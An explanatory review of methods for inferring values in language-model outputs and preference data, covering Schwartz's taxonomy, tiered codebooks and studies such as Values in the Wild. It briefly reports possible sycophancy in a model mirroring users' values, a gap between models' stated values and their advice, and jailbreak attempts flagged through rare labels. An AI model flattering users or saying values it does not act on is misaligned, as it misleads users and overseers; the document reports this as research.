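# Inferring the values expressed in language model outputs and text corpora: taxonomies, tiered coding and reliability

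## What it means to find values in text

Value coding means reading a text and recording which values it expresses, such as honesty, caution or respect for tradition. Social scientists have long done this with speeches and newspapers. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people now ask them for advice on questions with no single right answer, and such advice usually favours some values over others.

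Here is an invented case. A woman with a permanent post at an insurance company asks a language model whether she should leave it for a start-up. The model answers:

> Before you resign, work out how many months your savings would cover. If it is fewer than six, I would wait. But do meet the founders this month, because chances to build something of your own don't come along often.

One careful reader might label this answer *financial security*, *prudence* and *personal growth*, while another might choose only *financial security* and *autonomy*. Both infer financial security, although the answer never uses the term. The second reader leaves out prudence because checking your savings before you resign is part of caring about financial security, so a separate label would count the same thing twice. They also read the last sentence differently. The first reader thinks the point of building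 something is that she would develop by doing it, while the second gives more weight to "of your own". Neither has clearly made a mistake.

Published labels look much like these. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one example, a user complains of a mismatched role at work. They label a suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to use the time to build new skills "professional growth". In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-4o name the core value behind each option in dilemmas posted on Reddit. For someone torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it returned "Fulfillment" and "Stability".

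Often a text names no value and the reader has to supply one. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) chose the word "behind" in the title *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* for this reason. One of their examples is the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even someone who felt forced into it. The argument names no value, and it persuades only readers who connect it with one, such as living in a safe country.

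### What counts as a value

In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of existence, is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Most later researchers start from this definition. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Rokeach thought that everyone shares the same 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them.

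Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, kept much of this but described values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. The strictest requirement is that a value apply across situations. Security and independence are values by this definition, but thirst is a need, and a preference for blue ties concerns only one kind of object. Schwartz sorted values into ten broad types, which many text studies have since used.

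Huang and colleagues wanted a definition they could apply to a single conversation. They define an AI value as a normative consideration (one about what ought to be) that guides how a model reasons about a response or settles on one. Rokeach and Schwartz attribute values to a person or a group and expect them to persist from one situation to the next. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a consideration that appears in one answer about gambling is enough. That is one reason they ended up with 3,307 values where Rokeach had 36. Another is that the length of a list is partly a practical choice. Schwartz also thought the number of specific values one could study was almost infinite, and he chose a short list because it was more useful.

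Loosely, a value is a consideration about what is good or important that guides a choice or judgement. This sense covers all three definitions well enough for coding.

The word "guides" is a problem because saying that a consideration guided an answer is a claim about how the answer came about, which nobody can see by reading it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Huang and colleagues use a safer wording, describing a value as a normative consideration that *appears* to influence a response. They add that they judge this from observable patterns and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

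### Mentioning, expressing, holding and causing

Someone who finds financial security in the career advice above could mean any of four things:

- The text **mentions** financial security. The subject comes up.
- The text **expresses** it. The passage states, supports or opposes the value, whether or not its author holds it.
- The author **holds** it. The model cares about financial security, in whatever sense a model can, beyond this one answer.
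- The value **causes** the author's behaviour. The model wrote what it wrote because of that value.

A coder can tell from the text alone whether it mentions or expresses a value, but needs other evidence to claim that the author holds that value or that it caused what the author wrote.

Telling whether a text expresses a value or only mentions it takes some care. A history lesson may report that families in the 1930s prized a steady wage without taking a view on whether they were right. Researchers in language technology draw a similar distinction between *use*, which is employing words to say something, and *mention*, which is talking about the words themselves or reporting what someone else said. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with automatic filters that may flag a rebuttal as harmful because it repeats the hateful or false statement it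 rebuts. A value coder who works from keywords can make the same error. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, guard against it with two passes. A model first identifies the values present in a text, then marks whether the text endorses each one, discourages it or discusses it neutrally.

The gap between expressing a value and holding it is wider. Suppose a user asks Claude to write a prayer. Religious devotion shapes every line of the prayer, so the label "religious devotion" fits the Anthropic definition. The people who checked the labels for Huang and colleagues ran into this case, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether Claude holds the value. Claude refuses to write content it strongly disagrees with, so its willingness to write the prayer suggests some acceptance, but going along with a request is different from endorsing a view. The same difficulty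 arises with human authors, since a speechwriter can express a candidate's patriotism without sharing it.

If a model can be said to hold values, its actions should be at least somewhat consistent with the values it professes. Rakshit and colleagues tested this with four models. They asked each model how far advice in a given situation should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, then had it write the advice. Another language model scored the values that the advice expressed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the two, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, while random labels scored about 0.30. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, because the scoring model's labels matched human ones well but far from perfectly. Still, the result is in line with *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which covers six models and reports a substantial gap between the values they state and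 the actions they select. A model's stated values seem to predict the values in its advice only weakly.

Identifying which values caused a choice is harder still, for people as well as models. According to Schwartz (2022), people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions; they tend to notice their values when a decision sets two of them against each other. So even a sincere explanation ("I stayed because security matters to me") doesn't establish what caused the choice.

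Researchers can also intervene on a language model's internal activity. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected answers that expressed a given value and answers that did not, averaged the model's internal activity over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and shifting the model's activity along it made the model express the value more. This is causal evidence, which reading the model's output alone could not provide. But this method also relied on a coder, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the answers into the two groups, so the claim that a direction represents universalism, for example, depends on how accurately it sorted them.

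### Coders, codebooks, labels and tiers

A **coder**, called an "annotator" in many papers, is the person or model that assigns values to texts. A **label** is the short name the coder attaches, such as *financial security*. The **codebook** is the set of written definitions, examples and rules coders follow.

Codebooks vary in how much they leave to the coder. Kiesel and colleagues gave their coders a fixed list of 54 values. Huang and colleagues let Claude make up its own labels. In the prompt, which served as the codebook, they told Claude where to look (the user's values that the AI endorses, the considerations it adds, the way it redirects a request) and to name each value in one to four words. A codebook would have removed the first disagreement between the two readers of the career advice if it had included a rule that advice to protect savings counts as financial security and never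 also as prudence.

Their other disagreement, between personal growth and autonomy, might not need a rule. Huang and colleagues place both under a broader heading, "personal values", and at that height the two readers agree. This is what **tiers** are for. A tiered taxonomy arranges labels by generality, with a few broad groups at the top and many specific values at the bottom. A path through three tiers could run:

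*protective values* → *care for vulnerable people* → *elderly welfare*

The two ends of the path come from the Anthropic taxonomy, and the middle step is made up to illustrate what belongs between them. The broad groups form the **macro** tier, the middle categories form the **meso** tier, and the specific labels form the **micro** tier.

Few researchers use exactly these names, and their numbering can mislead anyone who compares papers.

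| Taxonomy | Most specific | Next | Next | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | Level 1: 54 values | Level 2: 20 categories | Level 3: 4 higher-order values | Level 4: 2 dichotomies |
| Chen and colleagues | Level 0: 2,288 values | Level 1: 175 clusters | Level 2: 33 values | Level 3: 4 dimensions |
| Huang and colleagues | Base: 3,307 values | First level: 266 clusters | Second level: 26 clusters | Top level: 5 clusters |

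"Level 1" is the most specific level in Kiesel and colleagues' taxonomy but the second most specific in Chen and colleagues'. All three taxonomies have four levels, so describing them in three tiers means combining the two middle levels into the meso tier.

Sociologists often use macro, meso and micro differently, for the size of the social unit (a society, an institution or an individual). The encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* describes values at work in individuals, organizations and societies, which are levels in this sense. The two senses are independent. *Elderly welfare*, for example, is a micro label in a value taxonomy even when the text is a national pension law, which a sociologist would call macro. Neither sense is related to macro-F1 and micro-F1, which are two ways of averaging a classifier's scores.

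### From questionnaires to language models

Psychologists began by asking people about their values. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon built one of the first value questionnaires around 1931, which measured the relative strength of six broad interests, including religious, economic and aesthetic ones. Rokeach later had people rank 36 values in two lists of 18. Schwartz had them rate 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7, and by 1993 he and his collaborators had answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries. Any such survey can measure only the values its designers included. In 2015 Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and to fill in Schwartz's survey. The themes in the essays matched the survey scores much more weakly than one would expect from two measures of the same thing. Text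 lets people choose their own terms, but someone has to read it. Content analysts did this by hand, marking passages under written rules, which is slow. Others counted words from prepared lists, which is faster, but a word list cannot distinguish a political party from a birthday party. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, list this sort of ambiguity among the method's faults.

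Trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples labelled by people, came next. Kiesel and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 5,270 arguments against all 54 values, about 850,000 judgements, and trained the first classifiers on the result. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the classifiers reached 0.81 at best and 0.25 on average. Language models then allowed researchers to describe the task instead of supplying training examples. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, roughly 105 million judgements. Scharfbillig and colleagues maintain that labelling by models still needs good human labels to calibrate and check it, and had 66 expert annotators label news articles and party manifestos in nine languages for this purpose. Political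 scientists can use such data to study how parties frame the same policy in terms of different values. Chen and colleagues used their labels to compare the choices of three models, found that all three favoured growth over connection with other people, and worry that advice from such models could make people's choices more alike. Anthropic suggests profiling a model's values before and after release to catch unintended shifts. Rare labels can also be useful. When "dominance" and "amorality" appeared in a small fraction of Claude's conversations, Huang and colleagues passed those cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around the model's safeguards.

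## Deciding what to code: stated, inferred and mentioned values

Before they label anything, researchers have to decide how much text gets one set of labels, whose values to record, what counts as evidence of a value, and how to record whether a passage supports or opposes that value. Many write down one or two of these decisions and leave the rest to the coder.

Suppose the woman with the insurance job writes to the model again:

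> My father always says a steady wage beats a dream. I think that attitude has held our whole family back. By the way, when could I draw my pension?

The model replies that her pension starts at 60, and adds that she should save six months' rent before she resigns. Financial security comes up four times in this exchange:

| Passage | Who expresses the value | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
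| A steady wage beats a dream | Her father | Stated | Supports |
| That attitude has held the family back | The woman | Stated | Opposes |
| The pension starts at 60 | Nobody | Mention | None |
| Save six months' rent first | The model | Inferred | Supports |

If a coder records only that financial security is present, the code is correct but omits the disagreement between the woman and her father. A remark about pension dates also gets the same code as advice to save.

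### How much text to label at once

The unit coded can be a sentence, a response or a whole conversation. In Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a public competition, teams built systems to label each sentence in about 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words, using 19 values from a finer version of Schwartz's list. Huang and colleagues instead collected one list of AI values and one list of user values for each whole conversation.

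The choice of unit changes how common a value appears to be. If one sentence in 20 expresses security, then security appears in 5% of sentences. If each text has 20 sentences, and sentences are independent, it appears in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of texts. Sentences about security tend to cluster in the same texts, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who compared them across two studies would mistake a difference in unit for a difference in how often the value is expressed.

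Small units also lose context. A coder can't tell what value "That is why I stayed" expresses without reading the sentence before it. Large units lose the order of events. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't show whether a value first appeared in the user's messages or in Claude's, and without that order one can't say who influenced whom. For chatbots, the best compromise is probably to label one response at a time and let the coder read everything before it.

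### Who expresses the value

A passage may express the values of its author, a user who asked for it, someone it quotes or a fictional character. If a crime boss in a thriller praises loyalty, the boss supports loyalty, but the novelist may be showing its consequences. When a model writes that scene on request, the scene also reflects the user's wishes.

The label file for Touché has two columns for each value but no column for the speaker. A news report that quotes a minister demanding stronger borders therefore gets the same code as an editorial in which the newspaper itself demands them. The labels are good enough for identifying which values are central to a debate, but not which values the newspaper supports.

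Coders can also easily confuse the person who expresses a value with the person who would benefit from it. Touché divides security into personal and societal according to whose safety is at stake. A senator who worries about crime against pensioners expresses societal security, because pensioners are a social group. The value is attributed to the senator, even though the pensioners would benefit from it.

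### What counts as evidence

A text **states** a value when it puts the value into words as a reason, belief or preference, even if it doesn't name the value. For example, "I'd rather earn less and be my own boss" states autonomy. When a text doesn't state a value, a coder may **infer** it from choices, framing or emphasis. Advice to save six months' rent, for instance, suggests that the writer values security. A text **mentions** a value when it refers to the value without supporting or opposing it.

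Vocabulary alone can justify coding a value only as mentioned. Under Touché's definition of "power: resources", which covers wealth and the control it brings, words like "budgets", "costs" and "growth" don't count automatically. Coders should mark the value only where money is an essential part of the sentence and matters to a decision, as when a writer complains that costs are out of control. A sentence like "The council has a budget of 40 million euros" doesn't qualify.

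Inferences vary in how far they go beyond the text. One way to test an inference is to ask what the writer could plausibly have written instead. The model could have told the woman to resign tomorrow, and nobody would have labelled that answer *financial security*, so the label describes something specific to the answer it gave. If every competent answer to the same request would get the same label, the label describes the request, or assistants in general.

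### Support, opposition and attainment

The simplest way to code direction is to choose between support, opposition and neither, as Rakshit and colleagues did. In *Value Lens*, de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025) graded it more finely. They had one language model detect the values in a text and another place each value on a scale from strong support to strong resistance. Neutral mentions have their own category, as does *reframing*, where the text acknowledges a value but changes its meaning. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (2026), by the same three researchers, also keeps detection and grading in separate modules. This separation is sensible because a coder can correctly detect a value but misjudge whether the text supports or opposes it. The accuracy scores in *Value Lens* cover only detection, so it is unclear how well the grading works.

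For political text, Touché coded whether a sentence presents the value as *attained* or *constrained*, which is different from whether it supports or opposes the value. "The flood destroyed 300 homes" presents security as constrained, although nobody in the sentence is against security. A columnist who mourns a felled forest and one who celebrates the motorway that replaced it both describe nature as constrained. "Attained" also covers things that *should* be attained, so "The river is clean again" and "The government must clean up the river" get the same code.

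These codes suit political writing, where parties often claim the same values and argue over who is damaging them. But coding a value as constrained doesn't mean the party opposes it. An opposition party whose manifesto is full of constrained security may care a great deal about security and blame the government for the lack of it. A study of what parties support has to code that support separately.

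Touché let coders enter 0.5 in both columns when a sentence clearly refers to a value but its direction is unclear. Even so, detecting values seems to have been harder than judging their direction. The best F1 score for detecting which values a sentence refers to was 0.39, while the best score for direction was 0.83. This gap overstates the difference in difficulty, because guessing between two options is easier than picking from 19 values. Still, a simple baseline system also did much better on direction (0.81) than on detection (0.24).

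### How the rules shaped "Values in the Wild"

*Values in the Wild* is useful for seeing how these decisions affect results, because Huang and colleagues published their prompts and ran more than one version.

Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations that users of the Claude.ai website had during one week of February 2025, about 91% of them with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each conversation as purely objective (for example, asking for the capital of France), mostly objective (asking for help with faulty code), mostly subjective (planning two weeks in Italy) or purely subjective (asking whether to become a vegetarian). They kept the mostly and purely subjective conversations, which left 308,210, or 44%. All their percentages refer to this group, so a value that appears in 10% of it might appear in as few as 4.4% of all conversations.

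They then ran separate prompts for three kinds of value.

The prompt for **AI values** was broad, and admitted values that the assistant only implied as well as those it put into words.

A narrower prompt, for **stated AI values**, covered only what the assistant explicitly said about its beliefs, preferences or intentions. It excluded ordinary politeness, unless the assistant emphasized it, and text that expressed values only to the extent the user's instructions required.

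The prompt for **human values** was also narrow, to protect privacy. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, who wants everyone to come so that the reunion strengthens family bonds. They would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", although the user alluded to the difference in cost.

One worked example shows how much the prompt's wording matters. In an exchange from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, a user who sells artificial food and decorations online asks for shorter product titles, complaining that one is too long and hard to read. The assistant shortens them without comment. For this same exchange, Claude returned four AI values with the broad prompt (helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence) and none with the stated-only prompt.

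The stated-only result is more informative here, because any assistant that wrote the short, clear product titles the user asked for would have been coded as expressing "efficiency" and "clarity". Claude also listed those two among the user's values, which makes this conversation a case of what Huang and colleagues call *mirroring*, where the user and the assistant express the same value. They found mirroring in about 20% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. They say that they can't tell how much of this is empathy and how much is sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. The product titles suggest that some of it is just the assistant following instructions.

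The line between stated and inferred values is less clear in practice than in the prompts. In another WildChat conversation, a user asks for proof that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden under Islamic law, and then for a text on the subject that reads as if a human wrote it. The prompt limited Claude to what users say about their own beliefs, but Claude inferred that the user held the values "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". The user may well be devout, but may also be a freelance writer working on an article.

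#### When the model states its values

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the user's values in each conversation, and checked how often it stated at least one value of its own:

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations | Share of these with a stated AI value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 59.2% |
| Mild support | 14.6% | 56.9% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 35.9% |
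| Reframing | 6.6% | 84.1% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 74.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% | 36.9% |

With the broad prompt, Claude found at least one AI value in 97% or more of conversations of each type, so the pattern disappears.

Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance forces a model to state its principles, and may therefore reveal its core priorities. The first claim is plausible, but the data don't establish the second. Claude normally gives a reason when it refuses a request but not when it shortens a product title, so the table may largely show when Claude explains itself. Other values could matter to Claude just as much even if it never has to defend them.

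Coding only stated values is likely to over-represent conflict. Reframing and resistance make up 12% of the conversations in the table, but about 19% of those with a stated AI value.

#### An unsafe comparison

Huang and colleagues report an average of 4.0 AI values and 1.48 human values per conversation, counting each occurrence of a label as a "mention". They found no AI values in 1.4% of conversations and no human values in 54.9%. They say this gap makes sense because Claude's values could be inferred, while users had to state theirs. The figures therefore don't show that Claude brings values into a conversation far more often than its users do.

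Their figures allow a fairer comparison. Weighting each row of the table by its share of conversations gives

0.282 × 59.2 + 0.146 × 56.9 + 0.096 × 35.9 + 0.066 × 84.1 + 0.024 × 74.2 + 0.030 × 91.4 + 0.357 × 36.9 ≈ 52.

Claude stated a value in about 52% of conversations, and users stated one in 45%. Under the unequal rules, the figures were 98.6% and 45%, so most of that gap came from the rules. Because the two narrow prompts aren't identical, even the remaining seven points may not be meaningful.

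The share of conversations coded as containing user values also changes with the rule. It rose from 45.1% to 64.3% of the same conversations when the model had to consider which values the user "expresses or strongly implies" before classifying Claude's responses. The task was different too, so the wording may not account for the whole rise.

Another of the paper's contrasts looks doubtful for the same reason. Huang and colleagues write that Claude's values concentrate on a few service-oriented ones, while human values are more diverse. The most common AI value, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4% of conversations, and the most common human value, authenticity, in 3.8%. But when they counted only stated AI values, the most common was thoroughness, at 4.0%, so by that count Claude's values are about as evenly spread as the human ones.

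### Prayers, sales copy and politeness

The people who checked a sample of Claude's labels kept running into three kinds of case that the prompts didn't settle.

A prayer written on request gets the label "religious devotion" under the broad prompt. It shouldn't get that label under the stated-only prompt, because any prayer has to be devout. A codebook can improve on both prompts by attributing the devotion to the person who will say the prayer, and attributing to the model only the values it adds unasked. For example, if the user asks for a prayer for rain and the model includes a line about forgiving one's neighbours, forgiveness should be attributed to the model.

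The reviewers found it harder to separate the model's values from the text's values in real-world material, such as marketing, than in short stories. A story's values can be attributed to its characters, whereas an advertisement has only the client's voice. When users asked for persuasive social media posts, Claude often classified its own response as "strong support" for their values, even though the task was to express those values forcefully. Some of the 28.2% of conversations classified as strong support must be of this kind, but nobody knows how many.

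Users' values present a similar problem. Authenticity was the most common human value, and the most common task in conversations expressing it was creating marketing content, followed by fiction and career materials. Someone who wants an advert to sound authentic has expressed a preference, but it may not be the same value as wanting to live authentically, and a single label can't distinguish the two.

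Assistants are built to be helpful and professional, and the reviewers struggled to tell ordinary politeness and standard service from something more. Huang and colleagues counted it all, reasoning that leaving it out would give an incomplete picture of what the system expresses. This is reasonable for describing what users encounter but less useful for finding out how models differ, because nearly every assistant would get the same labels. The decision has a large effect. Professionalism was the second most common AI value under the broad prompt, at 22.9%, but joint tenth among stated values, at 0.9%. The simplest solution is to give ordinary service its own code, so that readers can include it or leave it out.

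### Values behind a preference label

Researchers also look for values in data that contain no statements of values. Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Large collections of these marks, called preference labels, seem to record what people value.

An annotator might compare two answers about a persistent headache and prefer the shorter, more cautious one. She would give the same label whether she valued safety, valued her time, thought it more honest to admit uncertainty, or had spotted a mistake in the longer answer.

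An early audit of such data shows how hard it is to infer values from labels. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole set. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most common values, and justice and rights the least common. The researchers took these frequencies as evidence of the values that such datasets build into models.

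But they also classified the answers that annotators chose and the answers that annotators rejected separately, and the two groups came out almost the same:

| Value | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and human/animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

These labels capture the subject of the conversation, which is the same whichever answer annotators preferred. If they captured the preference itself, the columns should differ. This result was likely because the two versions of an HH-RLHF item are identical up to the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. In longer conversations, it probably never reached the part that differed.

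The audit also mixes the values of different speakers and does not separate supporting a value from opposing it. Obi and colleagues put the user's aims and the assistant's in one list, where a request for the nearest flu vaccination counts as information seeking and a refusal to help rob a dentist counts as duty. They also filed a chosen answer under civility and tolerance, although it goes along with a user who wants society to benefit women less. They rightly use this answer as an example of unethical content in the data, but their scheme has no code for opposing a value.

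#### Coding the difference between answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, converted each of the two answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

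They applied this to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, where they found the sort of difference that *Value Imprint* missed. Answers that complied with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers to every prompt are secular, the annotators' choices can't show a preference for tradition. A value may therefore be missing from an audit because annotators don't care about it, or because they never had the chance to choose it.

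Even a large, well-measured effect may have little to do with values. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, the annotators seemed to be penalising irrelevance, because sustainability had nothing to do with what users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

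#### What annotators say about their choices

One remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the features that distinguished the two answers. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of the explanations. The test was lenient, since 33.3% still matched when the features were randomly picked from those that did not distinguish the answers. The explanations do carry information, but about 40% matched none of the measured differences, in some cases because they were too brief or vague to match anything.

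A written reason is good evidence of a stated value. If an annotator writes "this one is safer", a coder should record that she stated safety in support of her choice. But she may have chosen that answer because it was shorter, before she thought about safety.

Other researchers record how annotators read. In an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), an annotator compared two answers about flavouring beef patties. She dwelt on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon in the answer that went on to win. Knowing this is useful, but her reading pattern would look the same whether she was amused or puzzled.

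There may also be no value to find. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot. They recommend checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item comes up again later, in different words or in a different order. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These checks won't reveal that two annotators are judging different things if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because each will answer consistently.

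### Why one choice fits many values

The difficulty with the headache answers is a general one, and a little algebra makes it clear. Let *s* be how much an annotator likes brevity and *c* how much she likes caution, with negative numbers for dislike. Suppose that these are the only things she cares about, and that each counts once. When she prefers a short, cautious answer to a long, blunt one, her choice establishes only that

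*s* + *c* > 0.

She might care only about brevity (*s* = 1, *c* = 0) or only about caution (*s* = 0, *c* = 1). She might even dislike caution but accept it to get brevity (*s* = 3, *c* = −1). Philosophers call this **underdetermination**, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. More comparisons won't help if the short answer is always the cautious one, because each comparison gives the same inequality.

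A matched pair, two answers that differ in only one feature, can help show which feature annotators prefer. In an invented example, 80 of 100 annotators prefer a short, cautious answer to a long, blunt one. The researcher then writes two answers of equal length, only one of them cautious, and 52 of 100 prefer the cautious one, about what chance would produce. When the researcher writes two equally cautious answers of different lengths, 79 prefer the shorter one. The annotators therefore probably preferred the original answer because it was short, and its caution had little or no effect.

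Matched pairs are hard to write. A warning makes one answer longer, so the other needs neutral padding, which may annoy annotators. A preference for a feature also doesn't show which value explains it. If annotators had preferred the cautious answer, it might have been because it protects the patient or because it is honest about what the writer doesn't know. Separating those explanations takes another pair, perhaps on a question where the facts are uncertain but nobody could get hurt. If annotators still prefer the cautious answer there, honesty fits better than safety. Pairs can rule out candidate values, but they can't prove that the remaining one is right, because there may be a value that nobody thought to test.

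Revealed preference theory, which economists have used since the 1930s to infer preferences from choices, recovers how someone ranks options but not why. Huang and colleagues cite it in support of reading values from what a model chooses to write. But labelling a piece of career advice "professional growth" attributes a reason to the choice, which the theory does not provide. The inference is usually safer for a written answer than for a preference label, which records only one choice where an answer contains many.

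A better objection is that the reason for the annotators' choices often doesn't matter. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model in training will pick up whatever feature predicts those choices, whether or not it caused them. This is why they worry that a model could learn to avoid the subject of sustainability even where it is relevant. The features are enough to predict what training will do, but not to say what the annotators value.

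Several research groups have tried either to narrow down the values that could explain a choice or to record several possibilities. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people indicate which features they prefer as well as which option. Someone who picks a mushroom and mentions its colour and shape has also implied that its weight doesn't matter much. Researchers at Anthropic wrote scenarios that force a model to trade one named value against another, such as social equity against business effectiveness. This limits the values a choice could express, provided the options don't also differ in another way, such as legality. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) attaches a set of possible value perspectives to each preference label instead of a single value. This is the most honest way to treat existing labels when researchers can't ask the annotators or write matched pairs.

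*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference labels into a short list of written principles. The list is easy to read and check for biases. But other lists might explain the same labels equally well, so it is safer to treat the principles as summaries of the annotators' choices than as their reasons.

### A rule for the codebook

A codebook for chatbot responses could settle these matters as follows. The same steps work for other texts if "the writer" replaces "the model".

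1. Read the conversation up to the end of the response, but label only the response.
2. For each value, record who expresses it. If the response quotes someone, speaks for a client or voices a character, assign the value to that person. Assign it to the model only if the model endorses it in its own voice or adds it unasked.
3. If the response puts the value into words as a reason, belief or preference, code it as *stated* and copy out the words.
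4. If it doesn't, ask whether a competent answer to the same request could have lacked the value. If so, code it as *inferred* and note the choice that supports the inference. If not, code it as *ordinary service* and count it separately.
5. If the response refers to the value and neither supports nor opposes it, code it as a *mention* and give it no direction.
6. For stated and inferred values, record *supports*, *opposes* or *unclear*. In political text, use a separate column for whether the events described attain or constrain the value.
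7. If the only evidence is that someone preferred one answer to another, list every value that fits the choice. Remove a value from the list only when a matched pair or other evidence counts against it.
8. Compare two speakers only on values coded under the same evidence rule.

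## Building a taxonomy from an existing theory

After deciding what counts as expressing a value, researchers need a list of values to look for. Many take it from an existing theory or an official document. They choose the source, set a few broad groups, divide each into narrower values, write definitions and rules for borderline cases, and pilot the scheme on a sample of texts before coding the rest. The most common source is Schwartz's theory, which comes with published definitions and decades of questionnaire results.

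### Schwartz's ten values and four groups

Schwartz reasoned that values serve three kinds of need: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and the need of groups to survive. He derived ten values from these needs and arranged them in a circle, placing two values closer together the more easily a single decision can serve both. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity is on the far side.

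*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. The table's rows are in the order of the circle, so the last row is also adjacent to the first.

| Value | What it covers | Narrower values | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided | Openness to change |
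| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources | Self-enhancement |
| Face (new in 2012) | Protecting one's public image | Undivided | Border of self-enhancement and conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of oneself and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
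| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | Undivided | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Humility (new in 2012) | Recognising one's own insignificance | Undivided | Border of conservation and self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

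The four groups form two pairs of opposites. Openness to change (valuing new ideas and experiences) opposes conservation (valuing order and self-restraint). Self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) opposes self-transcendence (putting other people's interests first). When researchers code texts with this scheme, the four groups are the macro tier, the ten values are the meso tier and the 19 values are the micro tier.

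The definitions settle some disputes between coders. In the career advice to the woman with the insurance job, one reader saw *personal growth* and another saw *autonomy*. Growth fits self-direction of thought, the freedom to cultivate one's ideas and abilities, and autonomy fits self-direction of action. The readers still disagree under the 19 values but agree under the ten, which combine the two kinds of self-direction. Only one reader had listed *prudence*, which has no entry of its own. The nearest value is personal security, which both readers had already coded, so prudence is no longer counted separately.

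### Where to cut the circle

Schwartz thought of values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and in 1992 he called his division of it arbitrary. Anyone who builds a taxonomy on his theory therefore has to decide how finely to divide the continuum.

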